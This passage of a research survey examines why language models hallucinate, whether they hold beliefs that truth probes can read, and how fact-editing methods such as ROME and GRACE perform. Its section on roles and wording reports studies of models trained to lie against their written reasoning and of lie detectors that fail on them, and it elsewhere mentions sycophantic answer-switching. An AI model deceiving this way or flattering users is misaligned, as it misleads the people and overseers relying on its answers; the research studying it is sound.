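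Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones they fine-tuned on made-up ID numbers and real book numbers. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines the two explanations in one bound, with one part for guesses about unseen facts and another for seen facts that the model stored badly. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) add that learning general rules uses some of the same memory, although this affects larger models less. The strongest models lacked few facts in tests by Calderon and colleagues, so limited memory is unlikely to explain most errors about well-known subjects. It may matter much more for obscure ones.

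*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that occur even though the model has the relevant fact. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed, presumably because short distances and walking appear together so often in training text. In another example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and it may still answer Einstein.

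They wrote 2,925 questions of the second sort, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and a final detail that rules one of them out. Across eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the deciding facts correctly. On 500 everyday problems like the car wash problem, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

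These results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' bound, which is a minimum and allows for other errors. But they show that a list of the facts missing from the training text wouldn't predict all of a model's mistakes. Hu and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing than their tests. Their proof that a frequent association will override a rarer correct one assumes that the details of the prompt don't change the relative strength of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also accept that a model may avoid the error if it has seen both cues together in training.

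### What "inevitable" means in the proofs

Some researchers have offered separate proofs that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its training. The best known is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which treats a model as a computer program that gives one output for each input, and the truth as a function *f* that gives the only correct output. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

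The proof uses diagonalisation. We list every model, at every stage of its training, in a numbered column, and every possible question along the top. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If we instead make the correct answer to question 10 differ from the answers of all the first ten models, and do the same for every other question, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

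"Inevitable" therefore means that every model fails to match some possible truth. Xu and colleagues constructed that truth so that the models would fail to match it, and they give no reason to think that the facts about photographers' marriages are arranged in this way. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as an error unless *f* gives that answer. The proof would also apply to a search engine or any other program meant to answer every possible question.

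*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to "generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating". Any sentence the model produces fails the request, and so does a refusal. This hardly seems like the sort of error that worries users. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from errors on infinitely many inputs that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

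That step is a mistake, because an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. There are infinitely many questions more than a billion words long, and nobody will ever ask one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable in the worst case, but prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as we like. The amount of data needed may be enormous. They don't assume that the true answers follow any pattern, so the data would presumably have to cover almost every question that people are likely to ask.

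Theorists have also studied whether a learner that sees only true examples can ever stop making mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a game devised by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. An opponent secretly picks one set of strings from a known collection of sets and reveals its members one by one. After each one, the learner must produce a member that hasn't been revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the sets in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner will eventually stop making errors for good, even though it is never told when it is wrong. Their learner could end up producing only a tiny part of the set, but later researchers found one that is guaranteed to cover half, the largest share that can be guaranteed.

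Panigrahi and colleagues studied collections of uncountably many possibilities. For any error rate above zero, they found a collection on which a learner can reduce its error rate to that level but no lower. The unavoidable amount of error therefore depends on how many possibilities the learner must allow for, not only on the fact that it learns from examples. These results describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, so they can't be used to predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

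### Repairing one fact at a time

In the birthday example, the 7,000 missing people account for 20% of the questions. If they are all equally likely to come up, each accounts for one question in 35,000. One person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so each has to be corrected separately. Teaching the model 1,000 of these birthdays would lower its error rate from about 20% to about 17%, and halving the rate would take 3,500 corrections.

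For arbitrary facts, the theory predicts that errors are concentrated on questions people rarely ask, so each correction helps less. The facts people ask about most are generally those repeated most in the training text, so the model has probably learned them already. A correction helps more when the model has learned a widely repeated falsehood, or when a well-known fact has changed since training. For the scientists in Hu and colleagues' test, a correction would often achieve nothing, because the model could already state the deciding fact when asked directly.

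## Whether a language model has beliefs that could be corrected

Someone who wrongly believes that Grete Stern married Walter Peterhans will name Peterhans however you ask who her husband was. They will also look under P for photographs by Stern's husband, and be surprised to hear that he came from Argentina. One mistaken belief causes all these responses, so showing the person the marriage record should change them all at once.

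A model that answers "Walter Peterhans" may be in a similar state, or it may have made a guess that is unconnected to its other answers. We can correct its belief only if it is in some state that makes it treat Peterhans as the husband, affects its answers to other questions, and can be changed. Hicks and colleagues doubted that language models have beliefs. Whether they were right depends partly on what a belief is, and the two main accounts of belief lead to quite different tests.

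### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict what it will do, whether or not anyone can find those beliefs inside it. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it wants to win and knows the queen is under attack.

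Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts about each case. In three they asked how likely something was, and in the other thirteen they asked for a decision.

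Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%. That single number predicts how the model should respond in four different cases. It should recommend a test if told to test anyone whose risk is above 20%, but not if the threshold is 33%. It should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, but refuse if the prize is only two points.

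Smolin and Wilder inferred a number like this from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent. They often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

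These results make it hard to deny that a capable model has something like beliefs. But in every case the model judged an uncertain outcome from evidence in the prompt, and a model could do that consistently while still answering erratically about photographers' marriages. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in both directions, and their test is closer to the errors at issue here. By Dennett's standard, a model that names Coppola as Stern's husband but can't name Stern as Coppola's wife has at best a partial belief that the two are married.

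It is also unclear where such a belief is located. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each passage of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage the model had written, so its opinion came partly from its weights and partly from the text in its context.

If a belief is whatever predicts a model's behaviour, correcting its beliefs is harder to distinguish from correcting its inputs. Putting the Archive's sentence about the 1935 marriage into the context would then also correct a belief, though only until the conversation ends.

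### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive winnings and may have no preference for them. However, researchers can read and alter every number in a model's network, and no one has comparable access to a brain.

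Herrmann and Levinstein think that training a model to predict text could lead it to keep track of what is true, just as it could lead it to learn addition. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but still gave them many true beliefs. Whether training has done the same for language models is an empirical question, and both accept that it may not have.

The usual tool is a probe. When a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A simple probe takes the list *h* for the last token and calculates

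*p*(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here *w* is a second list of numbers, which the probe learns from sentences that people have labelled true or false. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call *w* a truth direction. We can picture it as an arrow through a space with 4,096 dimensions, with true sentences towards its tip and false ones towards its tail.

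A probe that sorts sentences correctly might be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The examples in the table adapt and extend theirs.

| Condition | What it requires | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | "Paris is the capital of France" reads as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | Both read as true |
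| Coherence | Its readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "Stern married Coppola" reads as true and "Stern did not marry Coppola" as false | Both read as true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A direction learned from sentences about cities also sorts sentences about plants | The direction works for cities but is backwards for plants |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Pushing "Umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push leaves its advice unchanged |

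The accuracy condition is needed even in a search for false beliefs, because it is meant to establish that the probe measures belief at all. An interpreter of an unknown language likewise starts with sentences about the weather and the furniture. We could use a probe to show that a model has a false belief about Stern only if the probe had already proved reliable on settled facts.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of settled facts. The probe might instead detect statements that most Westerners believe, or statements that are easy to verify online. Coherence doesn't rule out these possibilities either, since what most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent.

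### What truth probes detect

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published probes that sorted true from false statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated statements cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detects belief should also work on negated statements.

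Part of this failure seems to depend on which layer the probe is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, they separated true from false sentences well, whether or not the sentences were negated. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and the country go together, and later layers seem to incorporate the "not".

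Other forms of the objection still stand, however. Poulis and colleagues score a probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model did have usable information about them. The truth direction for plain facts also turned by almost 90 degrees when the model was asked whether a statement was correct instead of just being shown it.

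*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with what a classifier could achieve from the wording alone. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where wording alone gave 49%. That gap is hard to explain without some shared signal for truth. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements got 7% of "smaller than" statements right in one model and 55% in a bigger one, although the two kinds of statement need the same knowledge.

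In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They tested statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But it scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes detected those answers reliably only when trained on examples of them, and a probe trained on them along with all the other material did well throughout. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply to only one or a few subjects.

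Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied the model's own answers instead of statements someone else had written. Their probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, moving the probe there from the end of the response raised its score for one model from 0.71 to 0.85. But a probe trained on one task rarely did better on a very different task than a measure based on the probabilities of the output words.

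True and false answers clearly differ inside a model, which weakens the Glasgow philosophers' suggestion that nothing sets the false ones apart. The evidence that models represent truth in a single, uniform way is much weaker, so anyone searching a model for false beliefs about marriages would be wise to train the probe on other married couples whose names they have already checked.

### Right answers that the model does not give

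If a model holds the right answer but gives a wrong one, it may have no false belief to correct. Gekhman and colleagues measured what models know by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question and counting how often a method scored the right one higher. They compared a probe of the model's internal states with methods that use only the model's output probabilities. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. It was 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B and 14% higher for Llama 3 8B.

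One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01. When the researchers asked it to judge the candidates as true or false, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally highly. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

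Saying that Gemma believed the right answer would overstate the evidence. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.47, so it rated the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. That answer ranked first only because every other answer scored below 0.1. These scores are evidence that Gemma had stored information about the bus, but a person who was 47% sure of something would not normally say they believed it.

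The practical gain was small too. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, averaged over three models. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the errors by the pattern across those answers. Using a probe to choose among the answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories, mainly where the model did not consistently produce the right answer. Where it usually answered correctly, the probe had little room to improve accuracy.

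They also tried to predict the pattern of error from the model's internal activity. This worked well for guesses, where the model gave more than ten different answers to a question, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. The errors that look most like false beliefs, where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, were among the hardest to recognise, with scores of only 0.59 to 0.67.

The strongest models lack few facts, so failed recall causes a larger share of their errors. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored obscure facts at a rate only a few percentage points below popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. If that holds beyond Wikipedia, many errors about little-known people occur because a model fails to retrieve the right information it has stored.

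### Steering as a test

Reading a representation doesn't establish that the model uses it. To test this, researchers can change the model's internal activity while it answers:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Steering adds a direction *d*, such as a truth direction, to a model's activations, with α setting the strength and sign of the push. It teaches the model no new facts about the question, so if a general push towards truth changes the answer from "Walter Peterhans" to "Horacio Coppola", the right name was probably already available in the model.

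The best-known early result, from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023), is encouraging. Shifting the internal activity of selected parts of Alpaca, a small chatbot, towards truthfulness raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method suits this kind of test because a model that has read about a misconception has probably also read the correction. Larger shifts made the answers less helpful.

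Ying and colleagues used a harder test of 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with directions specific to one subject shifted this difference by 0.05 on average in favour of the correct answer. In the earlier example, where "Horacio" had a probability of 0.50 and "Walter" 0.30, a shift of that size would raise the ratio between them from 1.67 to about 1.75.

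The push helped most, by about 0.10, when the model was already confident in the right answer, and had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong one. The broad truth direction, which worked well for detecting falsehoods, made the model slightly worse. It seems to meet the uniformity criterion but not the use criterion, at least on these questions.

Failed steering is hard to interpret because the model may lack the right answer or the researchers may have steered it in the wrong direction. Steering is therefore better at showing that a model has the right answer than at showing that it lacks it. It is also currently least effective at fixing the errors that most need repair.

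### Recognising a name

Steering has a much larger effect on whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of simpler features, to look for features that responded to only one class.

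The researchers found features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. A "known" feature became active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and an "unknown" feature became active for the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening this feature could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The researchers used random features as a comparison.

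Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and recognising a name suppresses them. The model declined to say which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin played. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, it said chess. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one that other people had written, apparently because his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

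Something similar could happen with Stern. If a model has seen her name in many lists of Bauhaus photographers but never learned whom she married, recognising her name could switch off the refusal and leave the model to guess. The mistaken state would then be about what the model knows. Teaching it that she married Coppola would fix this answer without changing the mechanism that led to the guess.

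### When the role or the wording changes

People can usually play a part without believing it, but it is less clear that a model can. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. When they then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. It dropped less plausible roles easily, and it didn't keep up the Qwen identity in the same way when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed what the model believed about itself.

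von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false views, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. This fits the suggestion that a probe may follow the character's view of the world, although it could also mean that the probes were picking up something unrelated to belief.

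In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they revealed in their written reasoning. Lie detectors that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models, whether the detectors used internal activity or output probabilities. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

High certainty isn't a reliable sign of knowledge either. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) cites work by Simhi and colleagues, who found that after small changes to a prompt, a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer even when it could answer the question correctly. A model can therefore give a confident wrong answer in one context and the right answer in another, so if confidence were enough for belief, it would believe both.

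Chatterjee and colleagues instead measured how closely the model's internal activity for an answer depended on its activity for the question. Across six small models, this measure detected errors about 29% better on average than the best comparable method based on a single answer. A model's internal activity can therefore contain signs of an error that are missing from its stated confidence, but these signs indicate only that the answer is suspect.

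### What would count as a correct revision

Even if we found a false belief inside a model, it might not be clear how to revise it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) sets out twelve problems with revising a model's beliefs. Several are old problems in the philosophy of belief that arise because correcting one belief can have consequences for many others.

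Suppose a model outputs that Stern married Peterhans and that she lived in Chicago, where Peterhans later taught. Someone then corrects the husband's name to Coppola. If the Chicago answer was based only on the marriage to Peterhans, it should change too. If the model learned about Chicago from a separate source, perhaps the answer should stay. The right revision depends on the basis for the model's other beliefs, which usually can't be recovered from its weights.

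A short correction also leaves out context. For example, "Stern's husband is Horacio Coppola" omits the years when this was true. It also isn't obvious that a model should accept every correction, since the person making it may be wrong. To test a revision, researchers must decide what follows from it, which is hard because most consequences are only probable.

Other problems are specific to language models. A model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, so it may be better to think of it as imitating many speakers than as having one set of opinions. Correcting what it says as a careful assistant might not change what it says as a conspiracy theorist, and perhaps shouldn't. It is also unclear whether an editor who wants to make a model less sure of something should change the probability it assigns to words such as "Horacio Coppola" or the percentage it states when asked how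 sure it is.

Hase and colleagues tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial text based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Because they had designed the text, they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each correction. Further training made the model accept the corrected statement, but its probabilities for related statements often did not change as they should. Researchers have since developed tests of "belief depth", which measure how far a claim inserted by training behaves like a belief.

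### Which errors involve a false belief

The two accounts agree about some of the five sources of error and disagree about others.

| Source of the error | Is there a false belief, judging by behaviour? | Is there a false belief, judging by internal representation? |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Not if its guesses vary | Not unless it represents the guess as true |
| It learned an error from its training text | Yes, if it repeats the error across many questions | Yes, if it represents the error as true |
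| The fact has gone out of date | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| It fails to recall a fact it has stored | Yes, if it gives the same wrong answer consistently | Probably not, if it represents the right answer as true |
| It misreads a document | Yes, until the document leaves the context | Possibly, but only in its temporary activity |

"Correcting its beliefs" fits best when a model has learned an error or an outdated fact, because its weights then store something false that an editor could replace. A model that never learned whom Stern married needs to be taught the fact, or trained to say more readily that it doesn't know. If the model misread the Archive's page, it may not be necessary to change what its weights store about Stern.

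The choice of account matters most when recall fails. A researcher who saw only Gemma's answers about the Volvo B58 would conclude that it believed BMW made the bus, and might try to overwrite that belief. If they also saw the probe's ranking, they would suspect that the right answer was already in the model, and might first try letting it reason before it answers.

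## Editing a single fact in the model's weights

Suppose a developer decides that a model's weights favour Walter Peterhans as Grete Stern's husband, and wants to change that one answer without retraining the model. Knowledge editing methods are designed for this. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Many later methods build on ROME and inherit some of its faults.

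### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. To find out which part supplies a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a method that runs the model on the same sentence three times.

In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its internal activity. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore the recorded activity at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the activity at that point must carry information about the answer.

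They did this for 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs in the middle layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, such as "Stern" in a question about Grete Stern.

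### Changing what the layer returns

ROME treats part of one MLP as a store of keys and values. The key, *k*, is a list of numbers that the MLP computes when the model reads a name. The MLP multiplies *k* by a weight matrix, *W*, to get the value, *Wk*, which carries information about the person to later layers. The edit has to make Stern's key return a different value.

ROME first computes Stern's key, *k*ₛ. The key varies a little with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end in "Grete Stern".

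Next, it searches for a new value, *v*ₛ, by adjusting the layer's output step by step, without changing the weights, until the model answers "Horacio Coppola". It also penalises any output that changes how the model continues "Grete Stern is a", so that the model still describes her as a photographer.

Finally, it changes the weights so that *k*ₛ returns *v*ₛ, while other keys return nearly what they did before:

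*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₛ − *Wk*ₛ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₛ)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₛ)ᵀ*k*ₛ)

The first bracket is the correction, the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix *C* summarises the keys the layer usually receives and is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by *k*ₛ cancels the fraction and leaves *W*′*k*ₛ = *v*ₛ, as intended. The term added to *W* is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

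The formula also tells us what happens to any other key *k*. Its value shifts by

*s* × (*v*ₛ − *Wk*ₛ), where *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*ₛ)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₛ)ᵀ*k*ₛ)

So every other key receives some multiple of Stern's correction. To show how large that multiple might be, we can invent an example in which keys and values have only two numbers each, all keys have length 1, and *C* has no effect. Then *s* is the similarity between the two keys, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles. The first number in each value favours "Peterhans" and the second favours "Coppola".

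| Name | Key | Similarity to Stern's key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grete Stern | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ellen Auerbach, her studio partner | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.6) |

Stern's correction is (−1, 1), and Auerbach's value shifts by 0.6 times that. Her value favoured neither man before the edit but favours Coppola afterwards, although nobody meant to change it. A key at right angles to Stern's, such as (0, 1), would keep its old value. In a real edit, *C* reduces the change along directions common in ordinary text, so the values of common keys shift less than they would here.

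Meng and colleagues tested ROME by teaching models false facts, which makes it easy to tell whether an edit has worked. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases after editing, compared with 83.0% before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer cut that figure to 10.3%.

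These results are impressive, but they only compare two probabilities, and the text that edited models wrote was less reassuring. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as famous "for inventing the first vaccine". The edit had carried over to new sentences, but the model had also added a made-up discovery. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims that are likely to be false, and that an edit doesn't carry over to the reversed question. They intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for correcting facts on a large scale.

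Another problem is that ROME's key represents Stern's name but not the fact that the question is about her marriage. The layer therefore returns the new value whenever "Grete Stern" appears in the input, even if the question is about her birthplace. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured the effect on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When they asked about another property of the same subject, ROME's new answer ranked above the right one in 51–67% of cases, up from 2–6% before editing. When they asked about the same property of another subject, the figure was 15–19%, up from 10–16%. So an edit to Stern's marriage is much more likely to spoil other answers about Stern than answers about Auerbach's husband.

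### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

ROME can change a fact without editing the layer where causal tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20 of the model's 28 layers, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6, the layer it normally edits. On a scale where 100% means that the new answer became certain, ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

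Hase and colleagues then checked whether edits worked better in layers where tracing had found more of the fact. They found almost no relationship in most layers and a slightly negative one at layer 6, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to be especially useful. The tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

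They suggest this happens because each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so a strong change in one layer can override the rest. If so, an edit may override the old fact without removing it. "Peterhans" could then resurface whenever a question draws on the old information in a way that the edit doesn't affect.

Causal tracing still has some use. Meng and colleagues used it to choose the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the editor has found where the model stores the fact.

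### Other ways to edit

For a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only by spreading the change over several layers, but it can also insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that don't affect existing knowledge. In the two-dimensional example, it could make a change at right angles to Auerbach's key, which would correct Stern's value completely without changing Auerbach's. However, this would change the value for the key (0, 1), because an edit in two dimensions can protect only one direction. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect many more directions, but still a limited number.

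GRACE and WISE store edits separately and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a list of keys, each with a stored value, and substitutes that value inside the network when a new question closely matches its key. WISE adds a second memory for edited facts and a router that selects which memory to use for each question.

### Tests on errors the models really made

Fixing a model's mistakes means replacing a false answer with a true one, the reverse of Meng and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues applied six editing methods, one edit at a time, to questions that a small Llama 2 chatbot had answered wrongly. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% for such methods in earlier tests. A form of fine-tuning called FT-M did best, at 61.1%, followed by ROME and MEMIT. WISE scored 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

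The questions were somewhat harder than those in older tests, but most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. Many earlier tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the right answer's tokens to the model one at a time. Suppose an edited model should output that Stern married Horacio Coppola, but it still outputs Walter Peterhans. Its first token, "Walter", is wrong. The tester then puts "Horacio" in the context anyway, and the model almost certainly produces "Coppola" next. It scores 50% for an answer it would have got completely wrong if it hadn't been given "Horacio".

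Yang and colleagues measured this effect on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B, putting task instructions before each question as a real application might. When the model continued from its own tokens, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%, and WISE's from 83.8% to 59.2%.

Older tests also cut off the model's output once it was as long as the right answer, and for most methods this affected scores even more. When Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped naturally, ROME's score fell from 78.3% to 55.6%, with another language model as the judge in both cases. One edited model gave the first Nobel laureate in physics as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name over and over. Another correctly gave 1 April as the date of April Fools' Day, but added that it ends at noon on 2 April. A reader could still learn Röntgen's name from the first reply, so failing this stricter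 test doesn't always leave someone with a false belief. But the second reply adds an error that the old scoring would have missed.

### When the fact goes in the prompt instead

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found another weakness in older tests. Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three popular datasets before any editing, so a high score after editing included many answers that had never needed correction. For their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, they used only questions that each model had first got wrong. There were about 2,000 of these for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, covering 26 topics.

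The study compared seven methods on five measures. Six methods edited or fine-tuned the model. The seventh, in-context editing, only put the correct fact in the prompt.

| Measure | What Huang and colleagues tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The question the model had got wrong | GRACE did best, then the fact in the prompt |
| Generalization | Rewordings, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Only the fact in the prompt helped more than slightly |
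| Portability | Questions that need up to six steps | Most methods did worse than the unedited model |
| Locality | Other questions about the same subject | FT-M and the fact in the prompt did best overall |
| Robustness | Whether the model keeps the answer when told it is wrong, up to ten times | The fact in the prompt and GRACE did poorly |

Adding one sentence to the prompt usually worked better than changing the weights. This is a serious problem for editing, because the sentence is easy to add and remove. But the prompt lost its advantage when the user told the model that its answer was wrong, because the model then often stopped giving the fact from the prompt. After edits with ROME and MEMIT, Llama 3 and Mistral gave the corrected answer almost as often after ten objections as at the start. Every method did badly on this test with Llama 2, so whether a correction survives objections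 depends on the model as well as the method.

Putting a fact in the prompt also had side effects. Only about 60% of Llama 3's answers to other questions about the same subject stayed the same. A sentence about Stern's marriage could change the model's answers about her career.

GRACE came first on efficacy in HalluEditBench, yet almost completely failed in Yang and colleagues' tests. The wording of the questions probably explains the difference. Huang and colleagues measured efficacy with the same questions they had used for editing, and GRACE works by matching questions to ones it has stored. Yang and colleagues added instructions before the question. On Llama 3, this alone lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. In HalluEditBench, models edited with GRACE did worse on reworded questions than the unedited models. GRACE seems to correct the answer only when the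 question is worded as it was for the edit, so it is of little use to people who ask it differently.

HalluEditBench also found that, even before editing, models that had answered a question incorrectly sometimes answered a rewording of it correctly. Those errors may have been failures of recall rather than missing facts.

### Facts that depend on the edited one

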